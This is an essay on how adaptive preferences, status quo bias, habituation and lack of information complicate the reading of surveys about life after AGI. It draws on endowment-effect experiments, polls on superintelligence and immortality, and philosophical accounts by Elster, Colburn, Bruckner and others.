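# Adaptive preferences and status quo bias in judgments about AI futures

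## What adaptive preferences and status quo bias are

An adaptive preference is a preference that has adjusted to limited options. Some theories hold that this adjustment makes it a poor guide to the person's good. Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one. Philosophers disagree about whether that is always irrational. Both ideas come from older debates about welfare and consumer choice, and they now bear on surveys that ask people what kind of world they want after AI can do most of what humans do. If a respondent says she would not want to live in a world where machines do all the work, her answer could reflect an adaptive preference, status quo bias, both, or neither.

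Her sentence shows a stated preference, meaning what a person says they would choose or favour, as opposed to what they choose in practice. Researchers could normally compare the two, but they can't here because the world she is turning down does not exist. It would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual and economic work that humans do. It would also require some way of organising human life once such AI exists, which one might call a post-AGI arrangement. Many such arrangements are possible, some generous and some grim, and her sentence covers them all.

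In the world she does know, most adults work for pay or depend on somebody who does, everyone ages, and humans are in charge. A preference shaped by the circumstances a person has lived in is called a conditioned preference. The term is neutral, since a liking for democracy or for the food of one's childhood is conditioned too, and nobody thinks less of it for that. So pointing out that her answer comes from inside a world of paid work settles very little. The important question is how that world shaped her answer, and there are at least four ways it could have done so.

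### Sour grapes and three things that resemble it

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and walks off saying he has no need of sour grapes. The term "sour grapes" means coming to think less of something because one cannot have it. Elster built a theory of adaptive preferences on the story in *Sour Grapes*. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* summarises the theory, this change happens unconsciously, in reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot get. On this reading, the fox would sincerely say, if asked, that he does not want grapes, even though he would have been better off with them.

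For most people, a life without a job has been available only through unemployment, illness or old age. If the respondent once longed for years of free time and saw no way to get them, she may, like the fox, have persuaded herself that such a life would be empty. But the fox wanted the grapes first, and she may never have wanted that much free time. Her tastes may have formed around the options she had. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) counts this as adaptation too. It argues that many of the preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational, and it uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to tell the worthy ones from the rest. So showing that a preference is adaptive does not by itself count against it.

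Status quo bias can produce the same answer, but whereas the fox disparages what he cannot have, a person with status quo bias may pass over something she could easily have. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, offers a rough test, which is whether she would still prefer the outcome if she learned that it was not the status quo. Someone who values paid work for the company and the sense of being useful would want to introduce it in a society that lacked it, but someone who values it because it is how things are would not. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for the status quo. Nebel's wording leaves open whether the preference is an error, which is more useful when that is in doubt.

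Habituation is the fading of a good or bad feeling as a person gets used to new circumstances. It affects rankings only indirectly. The respondent may have stopped noticing how tired her job makes her and how many evenings she loses to it, and so leave these out of the comparison. She may also picture her first restless month without the job and assume that the restlessness would last. There is some evidence that people make the second mistake. Bostrom and Ord cite research in which people systematically overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last.

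Lack of information could also explain her preference, without any bias. Neither she nor anyone else knows what life would be like under any post-AGI arrangement. Nebel gives the example of a satisfied owner of Apple computers who has never had a PC. A PC might be better in some ways and worse in others, so the owner sticks with the safe option.

The distinction matters because different things would change her mind in each case. If she only lacked information, a good description of the alternative might be enough. A description would do little about status quo bias, where the answer depends on which option counts as the existing one. If habituation is at work, she might need to live with the change for a while before she could learn much from her feelings. If her preference has adapted to narrow options, the natural test is to make the wider options real, which no survey can do. One answer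 may reflect all four, along with good reasons.

### Mugs and chocolate

Some of the evidence that people favour what they already have comes from experiments with small objects. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) tested three groups of students at the University of Victoria. The 76 students in the first group each received a coffee mug, filled in a short questionnaire, and could then swap the mug for a large Swiss chocolate bar by holding up a piece of paper marked "trade". The 87 students in the second group started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. The 55 students in the third group started with neither and chose one.

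In the third group, 56% of students chose the mug, so tastes were fairly evenly split. But 89% of those who started with a mug kept it, while only 10% of those who started with chocolate traded it for a mug. The groups were comparable and trading took almost no effort, so neither prior taste nor the effort of trading is a likely explanation. Adaptation to limited options is also an unlikely explanation, since students could have either item.

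Economists call this the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, trace it to loss aversion, the tendency for giving something up to weigh more than acquiring it. In one experiment they describe, students who owned a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and cash switched to cash at $3.12, although both groups would leave with either a mug or money. In another, students who had received a pen were more likely than their classmates to choose it over two chocolate bars (56% against 24%), but they did not rate pens as any more attractive. Owning the pen seems to have made it more painful to give up without making it more appealing. If attachment to a way of life works similarly, a person could refuse to give up paid work without thinking especially well of it.

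Bostrom and Ord point out that the students may have become fond of the item they were holding, which would make keeping it a reasonable choice rather than a mistake. A mug and a chocolate bar are also close in value, so even a slight preference for keeping what one has could decide the choice. The experiment gives no reason to think that people would keep something they could see was far worse.

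Researchers also dispute how much of the effect the experimenters themselves create. Plott and Zeiler (2007), in *Exchange Asymmetries Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Endowment Effect Theory*, made it disappear by changing the procedure. Their 2005 draft, *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, reports that when the experimenter announced that the item was a gift and students chose by a show of hands, 84% of those who started with mugs went home with mugs, against 28% of those who started with pens. Plott and Zeiler then told students that a coin toss had decided which item they got, dropped the talk of gifts, put the other item in front of them, and collected choices on private forms. The figures became 54% and 67%, so students who started with mugs were no longer more likely to go home with one. Perhaps students had been reading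 the gift as a hint about which item was worth more, or did not like to hand back a present.

That is a serious objection to the classroom studies, but the effect is probably still real. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, ran the exchange with a representative panel of German households, following the procedures Plott and Zeiler had suggested. Interviewers handed out either a towel or a notebook at random and offered a swap at the end. Half the respondents should have wanted to swap, since half would have received the item they liked less. Over about 2,800 decisions, 32% traded, compared with only about one in ten students in Knetsch's classes. People who traded were also more likely to move home within Germany a year later, which suggests that the trait extends to more important decisions. But trading was unrelated to Fehr and Kübler's measures of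 loss aversion, so the effect now looks better supported than loss aversion, its standard explanation.

### Electricity customers

A survey of California households comes closer to the respondent's situation, because it asked about a condition people actually lived in. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how customers value a reliable electricity supply. The customers fell into two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group stated its preference among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which the survey identified as the status quo. Kahneman and colleagues report the first choices:

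| Customers' existing service | Chose their own service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 60.2% | 5.7%, at rates 30% lower |
| Low reliability | 58.3% | 5.8%, at rates 30% higher |

A pollster who surveyed only the first group would conclude that people want a dependable supply and will pay for it, while one who surveyed only the second would conclude that people will put up with power cuts to save money. Both would have recorded customers' answers accurately, but neither could safely apply the findings to customers who had lived with a different level of reliability.

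The survey is much weaker evidence of why the groups differed, because households were not randomly assigned to good or bad service. Kahneman and colleagues report only minor differences in income and electricity use, but they accept that customers with frequent outages may have learned to cope or found that candlelit dinners are romantic, which would be learning or habituation. Households that had no way of getting a better supply may also have adapted their preferences to their limited options. Both groups could even have been right about themselves, since a household that has organised its life around outages has less to gain from their ending. Kahneman and colleagues add that no such explanation fits the mugs, which students had owned for minutes. The mug study therefore gives cleaner evidence that the starting point itself matters, though for a trivial object, while the electricity survey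 concerns something people care about but cannot separate the causes.

In experiments with hypothetical choices, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found in 1988 that people are more likely to choose an option when it is described as the existing one. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of their scenarios with American participants. The effect held up for dividing a safety budget, choosing investments and choosing between college jobs, but there was little sign of it for the colour of a new car. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the colour is easy and the result is certain, while the other scenarios leave room to imagine costs and doubts that the text never mentions. If they are right, some of what looks like status quo bias is ordinary caution. Moving to a post-AGI arrangement would involve enormous costs and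 a great deal of doubt, so we should expect people's answers about it to favour the present too, and that preference alone will not show how much of it is bias.

### Distortion in both directions

The worry so far has been that people today undervalue what they have never had. The opposite worry is that people in a bad future would become content with it. Elster used this possibility against the utilitarian view that we should satisfy people's desires. If preferences could adapt without limit, any policy would end up satisfying them, so we couldn't use desires to choose between policies. In a milder and more realistic version, people who have adapted to deprivation can report more wellbeing than their circumstances warrant, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have stressed.

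Suppose machines did all the work, a small group controlled the machines, and everyone else lived comfortably with no say in anything. Two generations later, a survey might well find that most people liked this arrangement and regarded their ancestors' self-government as tiresome and unnecessary. That finding would be poor evidence that the arrangement was good, for much the same reason that the low-reliability customers' answers are poor evidence that power cuts are good.

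This rules out the simplest way to settle the matter, which is to let the change happen and then ask people what they think of it. The respondent's granddaughter, who cannot imagine wanting a job, would answer with preferences shaped by her own world, just as the respondent does. Today's enthusiasts for change can be biased too. Bostrom and Ord, who think that much resistance to human enhancement comes from status quo bias, concede that their opponents could accuse them of a bias towards the new.

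To check the respondent's answer, we first examine what the survey asked and what she meant, then how her preference formed, whether it passes the reversal test (in which someone who opposes a change in one direction considers a change in the other), and whether she has good reasons to prefer the present. We then consider the judgments of people who have lived through a comparable change, and a standard based on what people would be able to do and be rather than on what they prefer. Paid work is the extended example. The last steps cover choices that change what people will want, and how much weight a stated preference deserves.

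## Establishing what survey respondents were asked and what they meant

A respondent who says she would not want to live in a world where machines do all the work may well dislike that world. But she may instead think it could never exist, distrust the companies that would build it, or dread the layoffs on the way there, in which case her answer is not really about the post-AGI world itself. It makes little sense to ask whether her preference for the present is adaptive or biased until we know she was expressing one.

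### Robots, magic and a tenfold raise

Some of the most useful polls for this purpose come from *My hobby* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum by leogao, who reworded several questions and asked them again. leogao ran the polls through an online polling service in 2025 and early 2026, and about 200 to 500 Americans answered each question.

One question described a world where everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well, while robots did anything people did not want to do. 51% thought this would make the world better and 25% thought it would make it worse. Leogao, who had expected more than 80% in favour, wondered whether the robots had set off worries about AI taking jobs. The next version therefore had magic conjure up the goods and made clear that nobody else would lose anything. Support fell to 38% and opposition rose to 34%. A further version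 left out both the magic and the freedom from work, and simply had everyone earning ten times what they earn now, after inflation. That drew 39% for and 19% against. (These are paraphrases, as the post does not quote the three questions.)

With samples this small, some of the differences could be due to chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a result near 50%, that is about 7 percentage points either way with 200 people and a little over 4 with 500. To compare two separate samples, we add the two *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* terms before taking the square root, so the margin for the difference is larger than the margin for either percentage.

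| Comparison between versions | Gap in points | Margin with 200 people each | Margin with 500 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support: robots 51%, magic 38% | 13 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Support: robots 51%, tenfold income 39% | 12 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Support: magic 38%, tenfold income 39% | 1 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Opposition: robots 25%, magic 34% | 9 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Opposition: robots 25%, tenfold income 19% | 6 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
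| Opposition: magic 34%, tenfold income 19% | 15 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

The robots version seems to be more popular than the other two, and the magic version seems to draw more opposition than the raise version. If the samples were at the small end of the range, the increase in opposition from robots to magic only just exceeds the margin of error. Within the magic version, the 38% to 34% lead is too small to distinguish from a tie.

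All these margins are probably too small. Online polling services survey people who answer for rewards such as gift cards, then weight the answers to match the census, which usually adds error. No margin-of-error formula accounts for how these people differ from everyone else. The service's terms also forbade leogao from naming it, so readers cannot check its methods or record.

On the tenfold raise, 42% took neither side, compared with 24% on the robots, so the responses don't show that most Americans object to being rich. Some of the 42% may have been unsure, and others may have reasoned that if everybody's income goes up together, nobody gets ahead. The two questions also differed in more than one way, since the raise question doesn't mention giving up work. Leogao was still confused about what to conclude, which seems reasonable.

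### Four readings of a "no"

People don't always accept what a question tells them to assume, such as that the goods come from nowhere and cost nobody anything. Someone told that magic will provide for everyone may distrust the offer, as she would a caller promising to halve her car insurance, and say no before considering whether she would like the result. That could explain why magic did worse than robots. Many people also doubted that advanced AI was possible. When leogao described superhuman AI to respondents in mid-2025, only 25% thought it would ever be possible, and a rerun some months later found 35%. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that most people in Sweden thought five of the AI scenarios put to them would never happen, although they expected medical advances fairly soon.

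Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because the least believable offer in the LessWrong polls was among the most popular. When Leogao asked people whether they would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth" if they had the option, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were not sure. Evidently many people can set aside what they think is possible when the offer is personal and attractive.

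A "no" can also express distrust of whoever makes the offer. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Some of those voters might accept the same technology from a public laboratory, but the result cannot show how many. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. In the immortality answers, one person feared that only the "Ultra-rich" would get the longer lives, but may not object to long lives as such.

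Answers can also depend on the transition, meaning everything that happens between now and the world in the question. Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, shows how much this can matter. Leogao asked about being preserved, revived a few decades later and then living forever. Only 27% were in favour and 46% were opposed, although 66% accepted a similar outcome that didn't involve cryonics. The outcomes differ somewhat, since a revived person might have lost everyone she knew, but the 39-point gap is far outside any margin of error here.

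Much of the news about public opinion on AI concerns the transition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. An AP-NORC poll the next month, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that a majority were unhappy with the pace and eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. A person could hold both views and still look forward to a world without compulsory work, provided it arrived in fifty years rather than five. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that writers who describe good futures tend to leave out the transition. A respondent who reads such a description has to imagine the transition herself, and may well imagine losing her job and her house.

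Finally, she may dislike the end state, the world once the transition is over. Some people told leogao that God made us mortal for a reason, or that endless life would become boring and meaningless. These objections would still apply if the technology were certain to work, everyone had it, and its arrival hurt nobody. They are preferences about how to live, which the tests for adaptation and status quo bias are meant to examine. Fear of the transition or distrust of a company can also be exaggerated, but whether they are is mostly a question of fact.

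### Removing the objections to immortality

One way to separate the readings is to ask respondents to assume an objection no longer applies and see whether their answers change. Leogao tried this with the immortality question. The main worries in the free-text answers seemed to be overpopulation and inequality, so in another version Leogao asked respondents to assume that both were solved. The results were almost exactly the same.

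On one interpretation, people felt uneasy about living forever and cited these worries only because they sounded like respectable reasons. leogao similarly guesses that the objection is more about "the vibes" than any specific issue. If so, more information about housing or the distribution of treatments would not persuade anyone.

The other interpretation is that respondents never took in the new assumption. They may have skimmed it, or found an end to inequality harder to believe than eternal youth. Their worries could then have been sincere, and a fuller, more credible description might change their minds. Asking respondents whether the imagined world was still overcrowded would help distinguish the two interpretations.

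I doubt that the check strongly supports either interpretation, because only 14% had said no, which left little room for the answers to change. If a third of them objected solely because of overpopulation or inequality, and all of those people changed their answer, opposition would fall by less than 5 points, and the margin of error on a change of that size is between 4 and 6 points. Leogao also asked what people would choose for themselves, and one more immortal person would hardly add to overpopulation, so someone sincerely worried about it could still say yes both times. The same check would be more informative on a question about what everyone should have, or on one that most people answer with a no.

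The difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for the world shows up elsewhere in the same polls. When asked whether developing technology to extend healthy life should be "a top priority for humanity", 35% said yes and 35% said no. Many people who would accept the treatment evidently don't think society should put it first, and those two views are consistent.

Respondents also had to interpret the reassurance that they could change their minds "at any time". The original draft told them that they could die at any time, but the pollster objected. Respondents who didn't realize that changing their minds meant choosing to die may have turned down immortality thinking they could never end it.

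### Superintelligent AI, with and without conditions

The most lopsided result was on superintelligent AI. Only 6% of leogao's respondents thought building it would be a good idea, and 75% thought it a bad one. When asked about AI that recursively improves itself, 12% thought it a good idea and 69% a bad one. The difference in support is slightly larger than chance would explain. Since self-improvement is one of the main ways people expect superintelligence to come about, the difference suggests that some respondents were reacting to the word "superintelligent" itself.

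Real support could be lower than 6%. *Lizardman Constant in Surveys* describes how a small share of respondents in any survey give joke, careless or malicious answers, so most of the apparent support for a very rare opinion may not be real. Such answers make little difference to the 75%.

It is harder to say what the 75% meant, because people can use the same word for quite different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found this in 1,500 written answers about how AI models should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, but some people meant that the model should give sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted it to voice unpopular views. "Bad idea" is at least as vague, since it could mean that the project would probably go wrong or that it would be bad even if it went right. Specialists' answers have the same ambiguity.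 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and acknowledges that its results don't show whether a high rating meant that a scenario was likely, disastrous or both.

Survey respondents' meaning is somewhat clearer when they can choose a conditional answer. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, in which respondents were first given a short explanation of the terms. Its headline figure is that 64% want superhuman AI either held back until it is proven safe and controllable or never built. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates these two very different opinions, with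 30% saying never and 34% saying only once it is safe and controllable. For "expert-level" AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe. Only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible.

So 75% called superintelligence a bad idea when they couldn't attach conditions, but only 30% ruled it out permanently when they could. Different pollsters ran the two surveys with different questions, so we shouldn't subtract one figure from the other. Still, the most natural explanation is that a good deal of the opposition is to building it now, under the present companies and rules. A sceptic could reply that "once it is proven safe" can mean never, since people who think such proof is impossible can still choose that answer. Some objections also apply to superintelligence however it is built. Human enfeeblement, one of the reasons against development that people rated highest,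 could happen even if the AI worked as intended.

Respondents to the two surveys also had different expectations. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 49% thought superhuman AI would arrive within five years, whereas only 25% to 35% of leogao's respondents thought it could ever exist. Perhaps being asked *when* something will happen leads people to assume that it will. Whatever the reason, we can't assume that people in different polls found the events they were asked about equally realistic.

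The institute that commissioned the research, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the poll alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence. This may explain how the answers were combined, though it is no reason to think the numbers are wrong. An opponent of the ban could have reported, just as accurately, that 70% did not choose "never".

### Asking about whole worlds

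None of these questions about superintelligence describes what life would be like afterwards. The physicist Max Tegmark made an early attempt to ask about that, using the twelve possible futures set out in his book *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked people which they preferred and collected answers from 14,866 of them. The formula above would give a margin of error of less than one point, but that figure would be meaningless because the survey accompanied the book and was open to anyone, and people who seek out a survey about superintelligence are not typical of the public.

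The answer options also make the responses hard to interpret. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each option in a sentence or two, and most combine an end state with a ruler or a way of getting there. In "Benevolent Dictator", for example, an AI runs society under strict rules and most people think this is a good thing. Someone who rejects it might object to the rules or to rule by an AI, or might not believe that most people would approve. Some descriptions include a judgment, such as "Zookeeper", in which the surviving humans "lament their fate". Nobody builds superintelligence in "1984" or "Reversion", but the first prevents it through a surveillance state and the second by giving up modern technology. No scenario is a continuation of the present, so we can't learn from the survey how many people would have chosen that.

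The newest poll on end states is from November 2026. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and that respondents did not see these visions as desirable. With a sample that large, random sampling error is a minor concern. The finding is also more relevant here than a poll about the pace of development would be. But people who dislike a vision they associate with Silicon Valley may dislike the life it offers or the people offering it, and they may also not believe what it promises.

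### A checklist for published results

- Find the full question and the list of possible answers. If "not sure" or "only if it is safe" was missing, some people will have picked a side they don't really hold.
- Check whether people were choosing for themselves or for everyone.
- Work out whether the question concerns the end state, the transition or the people in charge. If it mixes them, a "no" could be about any of them.
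- Look at how the pollster found respondents, and how many answered. For a random sample, 1/√*n* is a good rough margin of error: 7 points for 200 people and about 2 for 2,000. A gap between two polls of similar size needs to be about 1.4 times that before it means much.
- Ignore differences of a few points among very rare answers.
- See who paid, and whether the headline adds together answers that you would rather keep apart.
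- Look for the same question in other words. If a small change moves the result by 13 points, as it did for the robots and the magic, quote the wording along with the number.

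## Examining how a preference was formed

Suppose the wording was clear and the respondent sincerely said she would not want to live in a world run largely by AI, even if it worked as promised. Some philosophers think her preference could still be suspect because of how she formed it. Elster presents this as a problem for utilitarians, using the fable of the fox and the grapes. On the utilitarian view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects never to get them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Similarly, if workers stopped wanting a shorter working week because no politician would grant it, their lack of interest would be a poor justification for blocking it.

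### Adjustment behind the person's back

Elster's (1982) *Sour Grapes: Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* starts from the feasible set, the options a person can actually have. When her wants go far beyond that set, sour grapes can adjust them to fit it through a causal process she is unaware of, which Elster compares to a drive.

People can also deliberately adjust their wants to fit their options. Someone who misses a promotion may decide to enjoy the free time that comes with the lesser job and develop tastes that suit it. Elster calls this character planning and has no general objection to it. It usually makes the available option more appealing, whereas unintended adaptation usually makes the unavailable option less appealing and often goes too far, leaving the person with more modest wants than her situation requires. For example, a man in a disappointing marriage can learn to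 appreciate the good qualities of the woman who accepted him, or he can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down.

Elster distinguishes adaptation from wishful thinking, precommitment and manipulation, which a survey could easily confuse with it. Wishful thinking distorts a person's beliefs, such as whether AI could run a country, whereas adaptation changes her preferences, such as whether she would want it to if it could. In precommitment, people restrict their own options because of what they already prefer, as a country might if it banned AI from public office out of attachment to self-government. In manipulation, someone else shapes a person's preferences. Elster doubts that rulers can deliberately make their subjects content with little, and thinks subjects do this for themselves because constant frustration is intolerable.

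The fourth is learning. Elster imagines a farm labourer who moves reluctantly to the city and comes to prefer it. If he would still prefer the city after returning to the farm, he has probably learned something about the two lives, but if he would then prefer the farm again, he has probably just adapted to wherever he lives. This test is only a rough guide, because addiction can also make a preference hard to reverse.

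### Would the preference survive wider options?

We can rarely watch a preference form, so Elster looks for signs that remain afterwards. One sign is that a person wants to do something and knows she is free to do it and free not to. Necessity can't have shaped that want, though other disreputable influences might have. Another is that she has many wants she can't satisfy, which suggests she has not adapted all of them to her circumstances.

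Elster also tentatively proposes a formal condition that a change in the available options should never reverse a strict preference between two options. It may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference. If the fox prefers raspberries to strawberries, giving up on the grapes should not make him prefer strawberries. A man violates the condition if, while free, he would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather a prisoner than a guard, but once inside the camp would rather be a guard than a civilian, and rather a civilian than a prisoner. Two of his three comparisons have reversed, although only his options have changed.

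Nebel's test for status quo bias changes which arrangement is the status quo, whereas Elster's condition can keep the status quo and add an alternative. Elster's condition works better as a warning sign than as a definition. A person who learns new facts may reverse a ranking for good reasons, so the comparison has to hold her information fixed. And a fox who merely became indifferent to grapes would satisfy the condition, even if he was unaware of the process that changed his preference.

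When options widen, an adapted person may readapt, as the labourer did, or she may be released from adaptation and start wanting more than she has. Elster sees a possible case of release in *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study that found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of it were better. The usual explanation is that good chances inflated the soldiers' expectations. Elster suggests that once promotion became common and fair enough, soldiers may have stopped telling themselves that they didn't want it. If AI first freed some people from work, the rest might become unhappier with their jobs for the same reason, and a pollster could easily misread that as evidence that the change was a mistake.

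Elster thinks release from adaptive preferences can be worth some unhappiness. He imagines people who are content before the Industrial Revolution and would vote against it. Afterwards they prefer industrial life, want still more of it, and are less satisfied overall. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to recommend leaving them as they were. Elster thinks this is wrong because the new wants are more their own. He stipulates these facts, so the example gives no evidence about the actual Industrial Revolution. The argument also assumes we can tell whether a want has been freed or merely intensified. Elster says that past some point the pursuit of goods becomes an addiction, and a critic of AI-driven abundance would say that rich countries passed that point long ago.

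### Incoherence and hidden causes

Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they are not autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster never defines autonomy, and treats it as whatever remains once we exclude defective ways of forming desires. But we need to know what autonomy is to decide which ways are defective. Nor is a process defective just because it is unconscious, since hunger arises without planning and wanting to eat doesn't make anyone less autonomous.

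Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that the fault in sour grapes lies in the resulting preferences rather than in how they were formed. Character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences, and sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains it, the fox in the fable changes his mind about these particular grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes desirable. If he still likes his fruit ripe and sweet, his low opinion of a ripe, sweet bunch doesn't fit with his other views. A character planner can revise the reasons for a preference along with the preference itself.

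*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) extends this with an example about cars. A buyer with a long commute cares more about fuel economy than about an elegant interior. If she can't get the economical car, she may sensibly buy the elegant one. But her commute hasn't changed, so she has no reason to care less about fuel economy. This distinction is useful because people can consider what is feasible when they choose without changing their standards.

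Bovens's test is practical because we can apply it by asking more questions. If a respondent dismisses AI government as too impersonal, we can ask whether she wants tax officials to get to know her. Its weakness is that a sufficiently thorough adaptation would pass, since a fox who stopped liking anything sweet would have coherent preferences. David Zimmerman objects that looking at the content of preferences misses important kinds of adaptation, and Colburn accepts this criticism.

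On Colburn's own account, that fox's preference could still lack autonomy. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself that something is valuable, a person must be disposed to judge it valuable on reflection, and that reflection must be free of covert influence. An influence is covert if it has to stay hidden to work, so that it would no longer explain her preference if she knew about it. Colburn borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience want ice cream and suppose they want it for its taste. Once they learn about the advertisements, they either find some other reason to want it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he knows that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach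 them.

This seems to me the best of the three accounts, because it explains why most conditioned preferences are harmless. A woman can know that she values democracy because she grew up in one, and still value it. But the account requires us to accept Colburn's view of autonomy, as he admits, and to know what explains a preference, which is often the point in dispute.

### Two defences of the fox

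Donald Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, starts from the presumption that our preferences give us reasons to act, and he sees no reason to drop it just because a preference has adapted. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference if she reflected on it, even if she has not yet done so. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to prefer teaching may be very glad of the new ambition, and it would be presumptuous to tell her that she really wants to dance.

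That is convincing about the dancer, but less so where the same pressures shaped both the preference and the reflection. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman does not want to wash the dishes but has learned to want to be an obedient wife. If she reflects, she may well side with obedience. Bruckner accepts that the idea of reflection needs more work, since people can endorse irrational preferences, and requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Nobody has anything close to full information about post-AGI arrangements, so we can use his test to learn what a respondent would stand by now, but little about what she would stand by after living under them.

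Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, thinks philosophers should stop focusing on adaptation. He argues that when an adaptive preference is troubling, something other than the adaptation explains why. If someone settled for little because she was misinformed or treated unjustly, the problem is the misinformation or the injustice, which would also be a problem in a preference that had never adapted. Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader already locate the fault in the gap between what people prefer and what is objectively good for them, rather than in adaptation.

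*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptation involves an error of its own, the one the car buyer would make if she talked herself out of caring about fuel. Dorsey could answer that the fault is then the bad reasoning, which can have many other causes. That seems right, so calling a preference adaptive is not by itself an objection to it. But a history of resignation still makes certain errors more likely, which is a reason to check the preference, just as a witness's friendship with the accused is a reason to check her testimony without showing that any of it is false.

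### Can a world that never existed be sour grapes?

Elster's sour grapes mechanism requires a frustrated want, and people can't be frustrated about an option they have never thought of. For most people, then, disliking a whole post-AGI arrangement can hardly be sour grapes. Disliking parts of it can be, because people wanted to stay young and to stop working long before anyone thought of AI. The option doesn't have to exist, as long as the person wanted it and gave up hope of getting it.

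Most people in leogao's polls said yes to immortality, even though none of them can have it. By Elster's second sign, they have not adapted to mortality, or at least not completely. The few who said no are more likely to have adapted, though those with religious objections may always have held them.

Only a minority in the same polls thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, so most were judging something they did not expect to be possible. Convincing them that it was possible should soften their opposition if that opposition were sour grapes. If they had other reasons, it should make no difference or make them more hostile, since a threat is more alarming once it can happen. More hostility would therefore count against sour grapes.

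A softer answer would be harder to interpret, because it is hard to persuade people that something is possible without teaching them about it. The farm labourer example suggests a further check, taking the option away again. A respondent who returned to her old opinion on hearing that the technology had failed had probably adapted, while one who kept her new opinion had probably learned something. Few pollsters could run this check without deceiving respondents, but a long setback in AI research might provide a real test.

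Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes people as scaling back their desires to fit what is probable, or at least possible. If people adapt to what is probable, enthusiasm for AI can be adaptive too. Someone who believes that AI will run everything whatever she does has a motive to see its good points. To test her preference, we would have to convince her that this outcome was avoidable and see whether she still favored it.

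### Three people with the same answer

Ruth, Omar and Lena have all told a pollster that they would not want to live in a world run largely by AI. Ruth spent years fighting a slow and arbitrary housing office, and used to daydream about a machine that would settle each case on its merits in an afternoon. No such machine came, she stopped thinking about it, and she now finds the idea soulless. Omar, who has sat on a town council, expects an AI would manage the budget better, but still thinks people should govern themselves and live with their mistakes. Lena had never considered the question before the pollster called.

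| | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Adaptive, if she would warm to AI government once she could have it | Autonomous, if he decided freely and his ranking holds as options widen | No sour grapes, since she had no want to give up |
| Bovens | Suspect, if she still judges offices by speed and fairness | Coherent | Too few settled views to check |
| Colburn | Not independent, if her resignation has to stay hidden to explain her view | Independent, as far as we know | Depends on what she would judge, and on what prompted her answer |
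| Bruckner | Acceptable, if she would endorse it on reflection | Acceptable | Unclear until we know what she would endorse |
| Dorsey | Resignation alone is no fault | Judge self-rule on its merits | Adaptation is beside the point |

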